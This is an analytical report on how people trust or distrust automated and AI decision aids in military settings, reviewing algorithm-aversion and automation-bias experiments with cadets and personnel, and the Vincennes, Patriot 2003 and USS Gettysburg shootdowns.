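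False alarms and misses damage trust in different ways. A false alarm interrupts the crew, who usually discover the error when they check it. After enough false alarms, they may respond slowly, ignore the alarm or switch it off, as some F-16 pilots did with their ground warnings. They then risk ignoring a real threat as well. A miss gives the crew no signal, and they may learn of it only when an attack arrives. A system that rarely raises an alarm can therefore seem better than it is, because its users see few of its failures. Once the crew know about misses, they have reason to watch the raw radar data themselves, which helps them catch the next one but takes attention from other work.

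Seeing an automated system make mistakes particularly damages people's trust in it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing a statistical model make errors would put people off using it, in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first study, 361 people used information such as test scores and work experience to predict business students' performance as a percentile of their class. Before the paid round, one group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results. A second group made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

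The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's, with a correlation of 0.53 with the true results against 0.16 for people's forecasts in the same task. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 with no feedback and 2.47 after seeing only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

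Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both the human and the model forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. The same pattern appeared when people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task in which human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error.

Some of these people's distrust of the models is understandable. In the business-student task, the model's estimates were off by about 23 percentiles on average and people's by about 27, so participants saw a model that was often badly wrong and only somewhat better than they were. Choosing the model would have earned them about 40 cents more on average in the first study. The distrust is harder to excuse in the airline results, where the model's advantage was large.

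Aversion is also far from universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is compatible with the Dietvorst studies, in which participants who had not seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in human forecasts. People may start out favourable to algorithms and turn against them after seeing them make errors.

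Logg and colleagues' participants followed algorithmic advice even though they could not see how the algorithm reached it, which suggests that opaque reasoning does not cause under-trust by itself. Opacity probably matters more after a mistake. If a crew knows that its classifier confuses buses with missile launchers in low light, it can distrust the launcher labels at dusk and rely on the others, but if it doesn't know why the classifier failed, it can only trust all the labels less.

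People are also reluctant to give up control. Dietvorst and colleagues found participants more willing to choose a model's forecasts over another person's than over their own, and suggested that aversion to algorithms may be stronger in people at risk of being replaced by one. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports later experiments in which people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. In an armed force, a veto might therefore make operators more willing to accept a system without improving its decisions.

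Fear of blame may have a similar effect. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. An officer who expects that reaction has a reason to reject good advice from a machine. But fear of blame can also lead officers to defer to the machine, since an officer who overrides it and turns out to be wrong has nobody else to blame. Which fear is stronger presumably depends on what commanders have punished in the past.

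### Why agreement does not measure trust

Many studies of trust in AI count how often a person follows a system's output. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers use this count to measure both trust and reliance, although the two are different. Skitka's students gave the aid a low rating but followed it anyway, so a count of agreement would have overstated their trust. In the Dietvorst studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so the same count would have understated their trust in the model.

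How often operators agree with a system also doesn't show whether they relied on it when they should have. Suppose 90 of a system's 100 recommendations are right. One operator rejects only the ten wrong ones. Another rejects ten at random and so, on average, catches only one of the errors. Both agree with the system 90% of the time. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong, as Skitka did by planting errors. Recording what operators thought before they saw the output also helps, because someone who had already reached the same conclusion may not have relied on the system at all.

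Asking people how much they trust a system is an imperfect way to measure trust. Ventura and colleagues showed each of 418 UK adults 15 skin lesions, with an AI's cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy. They had difficulty separating the three, and their ratings did not come closer to the AI's real performance as they saw more cases. This may be because the researchers did not show them the true diagnoses. A targeting analyst who seldom finds out what a strike hit is in a similar position.

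Benk and Sokol object more broadly that trust can be well calibrated only if there is a correct answer to compare with the system's output. A label such as "tank" can be checked this way, at least in principle. A language model's advice on which targets would most weaken an enemy may have no correct answer, because the best choice depends on what the commander wants and on options nobody has considered. In their example, a hiker follows an AI's correct advice about the shortest path and gets hurt in a storm because the path has no shelter. The hiker was justified in trusting the advice, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about.

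Other researchers have responded that a better formal definition would solve the problem, by comparing people's choices with those of an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of every outcome. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only after someone has decided what the options and goals are. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined tasks, and checking whether a radar track is hostile is one such task. Their objection is stronger for planning and summarising, where a commander could agree with every statement a language model makes and still miss a better option that the model left out.

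## How do soldiers respond to AI advice in experiments?

Most experiments on trust in machines have used students, pilots or paid volunteers. Researchers have recently run similar experiments on military tasks, some with cadets and serving personnel, and the results seem to conflict. Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from an AI system, and Australian cadets took little notice of AI labels. American cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, while civilians in another experiment changed most of the judgments that a robot contradicted.

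### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants judged each aircraft by three features, such as the shape of the tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, and part or all of a feature was hidden.

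After most answers, participants received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, but they decided at random whether the advice would be right.

To study how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it, Horowitz and Kahn combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for those in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their reading, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely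 on it about as much as they should.

But the curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether they corrected an error or made one, so it measures reliance on AI, which may or may not be biased. Better evidence for the researchers' interpretation comes from participants who had done badly in practice. When those with little AI background switched answers on AI advice, only about half of the switches were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. However, few participants were at the top of the range, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

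The task was also very hard for most people. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. People who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers in response to AI advice more than 25% of the time, while those with perfect scores did so 18% of the time. It is sensible for low scorers to switch more often, because someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses little by listening to an adviser.

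### Were the West Point cadets better calibrated?

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After receiving advice, the cadets changed 14% of their answers and the comparison group changed 23%. The researchers conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

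The cadets may have switched less often than the public because they were better at the task. In practice they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public. A cadet who disagrees with an adviser of unknown quality has good reason to keep the first answer, while someone who is guessing has almost none. The public would therefore have had reason to switch more often even if they had understood AI as well as the cadets did, so the cadets' lower switching rate does not by itself show that their understanding of AI made the difference.

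The results for wrong advice are more informative. They cover only AI advice and only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals appear to include rounds with right advice, which could not mislead anyone. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

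This gap is more impressive in one respect because the cadets started with more right answers. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only people who were right at first. If practice scores are a rough guide to the accuracy of first answers, the cadets gave up about 11% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and the public gave up about 35%.

But the cadets' accuracy may also have protected them, because the practice rounds had just shown them that they were good at the task. Adjusting for practice scores could remove only part of any such effect, because five rounds are a poor measure of skill. If everyone in the public sample had guessed, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The actual figure was 25, so most of the variation was probably luck.

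The cadets were about as reluctant to take advice from a human as from an AI. In a separate set of figures in the paper, they switched their answers 6.5% of the time for an AI and 6.1% for a human analyst. These rates are about half the 14% given elsewhere, and the paper does not explain the difference. The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is easier to explain by confidence in their own answers than by their knowledge of AI, which would presumably have led them to treat the two advisers differently.

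The best evidence of calibration is that the cadets responded to the description of the adviser, which was the only information anyone had about its reliability. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1% respectively. Both figures are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of those. Taken literally, they would mean that the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. The figures therefore don't show how often the cadets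 rejected a useful correction, and without that rate nobody can calculate whether their vetoes would do more good than harm.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were mostly men and more likely to have studied science or engineering. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Military training may explain some of the difference between the groups, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it does.

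### Approving a strike

Besides identifying a target, such as an aircraft, someone who approves a strike must decide whether it is worth the expected harm to civilians. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky studied this decision in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), using a close replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

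Participants judged possible strikes using intelligence from either the AI system or human officers. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from humans, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), one of the three researchers reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

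The serving personnel in this experiment gave the machine less credit than they gave a colleague. This matters because many legal and ethical writers have assumed that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends.

But comparing the two sources shows only which one participants trusted more. Suppose officers review a set of proposed strikes, half of them justified, and approve 80% of the set when the intelligence comes from humans and 70% when it comes from AI. They trust the human intelligence more, but they still approve too many strikes based on AI intelligence. The Israeli finding is good evidence that personnel do not defer to a system merely because it is a machine, but measuring whether they defer too much to both sources would require knowing which strikes were justified.

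The abstract's term for this result, "algorithmic aversion", may be too strong, because preferring a human source is an error only if the AI is at least as accurate. Extra caution about a new system is also easier to defend when a wrong approval could kill many civilians.

Closing the gap may not have been an improvement either. According to the abstract, explanations led participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. This is a benefit if the details helped them tell good intelligence from bad, but details can also make weak intelligence look better supported. A higher approval rate would not show which had happened.

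### Labels in a shoot-or-don't-shoot task

Some military AI labels what is on a screen without recommending an action. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of software in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. The team, led from the University of New South Wales, recruited trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

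Participants watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In every clip, someone appeared and pulled out either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone, and the participant could click a mouse to shoot. The researchers showed the clips with a correct label, a wrong label or no label, and made the labels look like those of a commercial AI system.

The first 54 participants saw clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The team suspected that the objects had been too easy to see, so it darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 participants. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels again had no significant effect.

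The samples were small enough that the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of the labels. The 27 participants who saw blurred footage made only about 108 decisions with each type of label, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Even so, a larger share of participants felt that a wrong label had harmed their decision when the footage was blurred (45.2%) than when it was clear (34.2%).

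Participants often shot people who were holding a camera, which had an unusual shape. The team's statistical model estimates that, in clear footage, they decided correctly about 94% of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when the person held a camera. The paper describes participants as hesitant to fire, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates. A correct label could have prevented many of these errors if participants had believed it.

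The participants had little reason to believe the AI's labels, because about half of the ones they saw were wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after they first saw it make a mistake. In an article published by the Australian Army Research Centre, the team suggests that people may sometimes give an AI system's output no weight, contrary to what most researchers assume. That is a plausible account of this experiment, but participants might have responded differently to labels that were right 95% of the time.

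### Reversing a judgment on random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. The researchers tested 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 online, using an invented drone-warfare task. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which one it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

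When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3% of their judgments in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy in these trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answers, so the average drop in accuracy across all trials was about half as large. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

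Participants deferred to the robot most often when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who reversed a judgment had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Online participants also rated the robot's ability at the task above their own, at 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale. A humanlike manner had only a small effect. People reversed 65.1% of judgments when the robot was a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box, and 67.9% when it was a talking humanoid.

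The participants trusted the robot too much, since its advice was worthless, but they had no good way to discover this. The researchers never told them who had been right, and the symbol was no longer on the screen. It is reasonable to defer to an adviser who seems more capable in that position. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

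Cadets can be easy to sway too, at least on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of them changed their judgment, and the share was almost the same with the robot (49%) as with the human (48%). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

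### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | When advice appeared | Could participants check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | After their first answer | Yes, in easier rounds | Switched on AI advice 16% to 25% of the time, depending on AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | After their first answer | Yes, in easier rounds | Cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, the public 18.2% |
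| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Before their decision | More easily when they saw more detail | Approved more strikes on human intelligence, until they saw more detail |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 cadets | During the clip | Yes, by looking | No significant effect of labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | After their first answer | Only from memory | Reversed 58.3% and 67.3% of judgments when the robot disagreed |

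Military experience alone does not explain the pattern. Cadets did better than the public on the aircraft task, but nearly half of Tossell's cadets changed a moral judgment on request. Only the Israeli study tested a large group of military personnel, and cadets have little or no experience of approving real attacks. Expertise may matter more than military service. In a controlled study of people working with AI agents, Hood (2023) found that self-described experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms, even though experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI's recommendations were easier to explain.

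The results fit better with the explanation that people rely on advice more when they can't check it. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time but only a faint memory to check the advice against, and most of them deferred to it. The Australian cadets could watch the person on the screen, and they mostly relied on what they saw. Participants in the Israeli study seem to have cared less about the source of the intelligence when they had more of it. People also relied on advice more when they were bad at the aircraft task or unsure of their memory. This explanation is tentative, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Also, when blurred footage made checking harder, the Australian cadets made more errors, but the labels still had no significant effect on their decisions.

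Time pressure probably increases reliance on AI advice, but these studies barely test this. In the nine-country survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer on AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds could combine less time with more hidden features, so either may have caused the increase. Several Australian participants found their 20-second clips too slow, so they had plenty of time to disregard the labels.

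The effect of high stakes depends on what the machine recommends. In the Israeli study, participants had to approve or refuse strikes, so someone who distrusted the AI and someone who was afraid of killing civilians would both refuse. Holbrook's robot could recommend holding fire as well as shooting. His participants were also reluctant to kill, and were less likely to abandon a judgment that a target was civilian than one that it was hostile. But that reluctance did not make them distrust the robot in general. High stakes may therefore make people more cautious about attacking without making them more sceptical of machines.

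Whether people make a judgment before or after seeing the advice also matters. In the aircraft and drone tasks, participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so they had an independent judgment to defend. Much targeting software proposes a target first, so the reviewer's first impression already includes the machine's answer. The West Point cadets' resistance to wrong advice may not carry over to people reviewing targets this way.

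In three of these experiments, the advice was right only about half the time. With two possible answers, that is no better than chance, so people who ignored it did no worse on average. But if an AI were right 95% of the time on the aircraft task, a cadet who never changed an answer would be right only about 77% of the time, compared with 95% for one who always followed the AI. These experiments are therefore much better for detecting over-trust than for measuring how much under-trust would reduce accuracy.

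### What survey experiments miss

Participants in the aircraft task made only ten decisions each, whereas Israeli military lawyers must approve every target, even when there are hundreds in a day, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. Someone who has already reviewed 200 targets that day may check the next one less carefully than a volunteer who has just read the instructions. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they spent about 20 seconds approving individual strikes with Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected militants. However, Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

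Short experiments also end before participants can develop the complacency that a long run of correct advice can cause. If advice is right half the time, the chance of ten correct pieces in a row is 1 in 1,024, so hardly anyone in these studies saw a streak long enough to make them complacent. The cadets had a low rate of following wrong advice from an unfamiliar system, but they might behave quite differently after six months with one that had seldom failed them.

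The participants also had no commander waiting for an answer, so they could reject a recommendation without explaining it to anyone. An officer who rejects several in a row may have to justify the delay to a superior who wants more targets. An officer might also approve a doubtful strike because the unit's procedures say to accept the system's output above a certain score. Kahn and colleagues point out that orders to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants could cause errors even if no individual operator had automation bias, and they suggest testing this with teams.

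A more realistic test would have serving officers work a full shift in their usual teams, using a system that was right about 95% of the time, under a commander who wanted results. Over 300 cases, about 15 recommendations would be wrong. Researchers could count how many of those the team stopped, and how many of the roughly 285 correct ones it stopped by mistake.

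## What happened when air defence crews followed or rejected their systems?

Air defence crews have faced pressures that the experiments left out: live weapons, a superior waiting for an answer, and the belief that an attack was minutes or seconds away. In three well-documented cases, crews shot down aircraft that posed no threat. An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet in 2003, and another American cruiser shot down a Navy jet in 2024. These few failures cannot show how often crews make such decisions well, but investigators established a good deal about what each crew saw and believed.

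### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The official inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the Aegis system on USS Vincennes had the airliner's correct altitude and transponder code throughout (US Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988). But Aegis never identified the plane as an airliner, because it was not built to recognise types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that this was "still a matter for human judgment". These findings contradict the common claim that Aegis identified an airliner and the crew ignored it.

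On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian military. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The table compares the data in Aegis with what the crew did, with times in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

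| Time | Aegis data on the airliner | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, transponder code 6760 in a mode that any aircraft can use | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for all aircraft from Iran |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military transponder code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
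| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire and kept sending radio warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began reporting that the plane was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

All 290 people on board died. About seven minutes had passed between the first detection and the decision to fire, and Captain Will Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about four of them. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed. The ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew ran the battle.

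The F-14 report probably began with a real signal from the wrong aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His transponder reader did not follow the airliner but kept reading signals from the airfield until someone adjusted it by hand. It picked up a military code that the ship's intelligence linked with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Aegis never attached this code to the airliner in its main record, but the crew were now thinking of an F-14.

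The false descent is harder to explain. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit what they expect. The inquiry also considered whether the petty officer calling out the numbers had simply confused the plane's altitude with its range, which really was falling.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, discusses a third explanation, from a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number early on, and the old number was later assigned to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then called up the old number would have seen the Navy aircraft descending. Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred, but his own timeline shows an operator calling up the old number for five seconds at 06:52 and getting a speed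 of 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was flying at about 385. The similar speeds suggest that the operator passed the figure on, but do not establish it.

The display made all of these mistakes easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from small consoles and compare readings to tell whether a plane was climbing. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats could still have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he did not look. He told investigators, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

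The two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified plane from Iran would have stayed "assumed hostile" anyway and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more likely. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the plane, so he was evidently still weighing the evidence. But Crowe was right that the initial "assumed hostile" label mattered, because it left the crew looking for proof that the plane was harmless. The plane did not answer their warnings, so they got no such proof. Its pilot was probably not monitoring the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft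 they were meant for.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same plane. Its captain judged the plane no threat, partly because it was not coming towards his ship and was emitting no radar signals. Two of his crew remembered thinking it was a flight of pilgrims to Mecca. The captain and crew had an easier decision because they were not in the gun battle, but they reached the right answer with similar data.

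Rogers also had fewer independent reasons to fire than he seemed to have. Fogarty lists 16 considerations behind the decision, including the military code, the descent and the apparent manoeuvre into an attack position. Several came from a few people who already believed they were watching an F-14. Headquarters agreed to the engagement, but it had no data link to check the ship's reports, so its agreement added little.

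The crew relied on one another's reports and did not check them against Aegis. They did not consciously reject its data, so the case is poor evidence of algorithm aversion.

### How Patriot's operating modes work

In automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, while in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

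In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot missile system as an Army psychologist. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Patriot works much lower, in crowded skies. In automatic mode, its operators had few chances to influence a decision other than by stopping it, and the Army's original guidance was not to use that mode.

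That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Scud missiles that arrived too fast for a person to manage each step. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident in the system afterwards. It then cut operators' training and staffed the consoles with less experienced crews. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode, but the warning had no effect.

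### The Tornado and the F/A-18, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the system came to classify a jet as a missile. The system's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although they could have been limited to those Iraq was likely to have. They were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them.

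Either of two identification signals could have corrected the error. The crew's equipment sent an encrypted challenge that the Tornado should have answered automatically, but it did not. The inquiry concluded that the jet's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

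The Ministry of Defence found that the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The crews had practised on generic threats, with little training in recognising false alarms. According to a separate American report quoted by FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had no way to know this, and waiting would have been a bad choice if the Tornado had been a real missile.

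Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. According to *Machine Failing*, pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, according to Hawley, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker, found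 a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, and killed the pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

The standby rule locked the launchers but did not require anyone to examine the suspicious track, so it was weaker than the human veto it resembled. Releasing the launchers also removed the chance to check the track again before firing. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and notes that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. His argument about blame is persuasive, but a director who does not know what his own order will do is not really in control of the weapon.

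### Why a rare error still mattered

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. Patriot destroyed eight of the missiles and probably the ninth. It also wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its 11 targets were friendly. As a share of coalition flights, the error rate was much lower, at one aircraft for every 20,500 flights.

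The ratio of friends to enemies also affects how strongly a missing identification signal suggests an enemy. If one flight in 1,000 had a dead transponder, about 41 friendly flights would have sent no signal, compared with nine enemy missiles. The true number may well have been higher, because the Board found that the encrypted identification system performed "very poorly" and had already done so in many exercises. A missing signal was therefore weak evidence of an enemy, and identification depended almost entirely on the classification criteria, which were too broad.

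The Board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It thought this suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Refusing every engagement would also have been a poor answer, because it would have saved two aircraft but let nine missiles through. It would have been better only if shooting down a friendly aircraft did more than 4.5 times as much harm as missing a missile. In 1991, a Scud that a Patriot battery failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers.

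### What changed after 2003

The first reform came close to that blanket refusal. After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule in effect stopped Patriot from being used against them. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

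The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, repairs to the encrypted identification system, better data links between air defence units, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence recommended checking each aircraft's transponder after take-off and modifying the Tornado's transponder so that any failure would set off a cockpit warning. The warning was a good reform because it did not depend on a Patriot crew noticing anything. A pilot who knows that the transponder has failed can follow the procedures for returning without one.

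The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers its most important change. It added oversight to engagement decisions, put cases like those of 2003 into training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In later tests of software upgrades, crews made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley isn't a neutral witness, since he worked on these problems for the Army and it ignored his advice. But the test results support his argument that teaching crews to doubt a system does not by itself teach them when it is wrong.

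### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired on two Navy jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman from a strike on Houthi targets in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Business Insider, and destroyed one. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. The Defense-Aerospace article *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the pilot of the lost jet saw the missile rise as the jet descended towards the carrier.

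The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025. In *Five minutes of chaos*, Air Force Times summarises the causes as a rapid series of missteps on top of a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, as Seawaves reproduces it, puts a lack of integrated training first. The crew also wrongly believed every friendly aircraft had landed.

Automation seems to have played only a small part. Gettysburg carries Aegis, and its crew depended on electronic identification, but the published findings do not describe a machine that fired by itself or a crew that deferred to a wrong recommendation. The case is a poor example of over-trust in AI but a useful comparison, because a crew can mistake a returning jet for an incoming missile, as the Patriot operators did, without a classifier first misidentifying it.

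### Authority without information

A general instruction to trust the machine more would probably have helped on Vincennes. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on Aegis data. But Patriot crews were already following that instruction when they shot down the Tornado. An instruction to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would have given the officers on Vincennes another reason to listen to each other and ignore their consoles.

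It helps to separate a system's measurements from the conclusions drawn from them. Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but people misidentified the aircraft. The Tornado's flight path did meet Patriot's criteria, but the software misidentified the aircraft. In both cases, a crew that trusted the measurements but questioned the identification would have had a better chance of avoiding the error. Trusting the measurements has limits, though, because the ballistic missile track that led to White's death was itself false.

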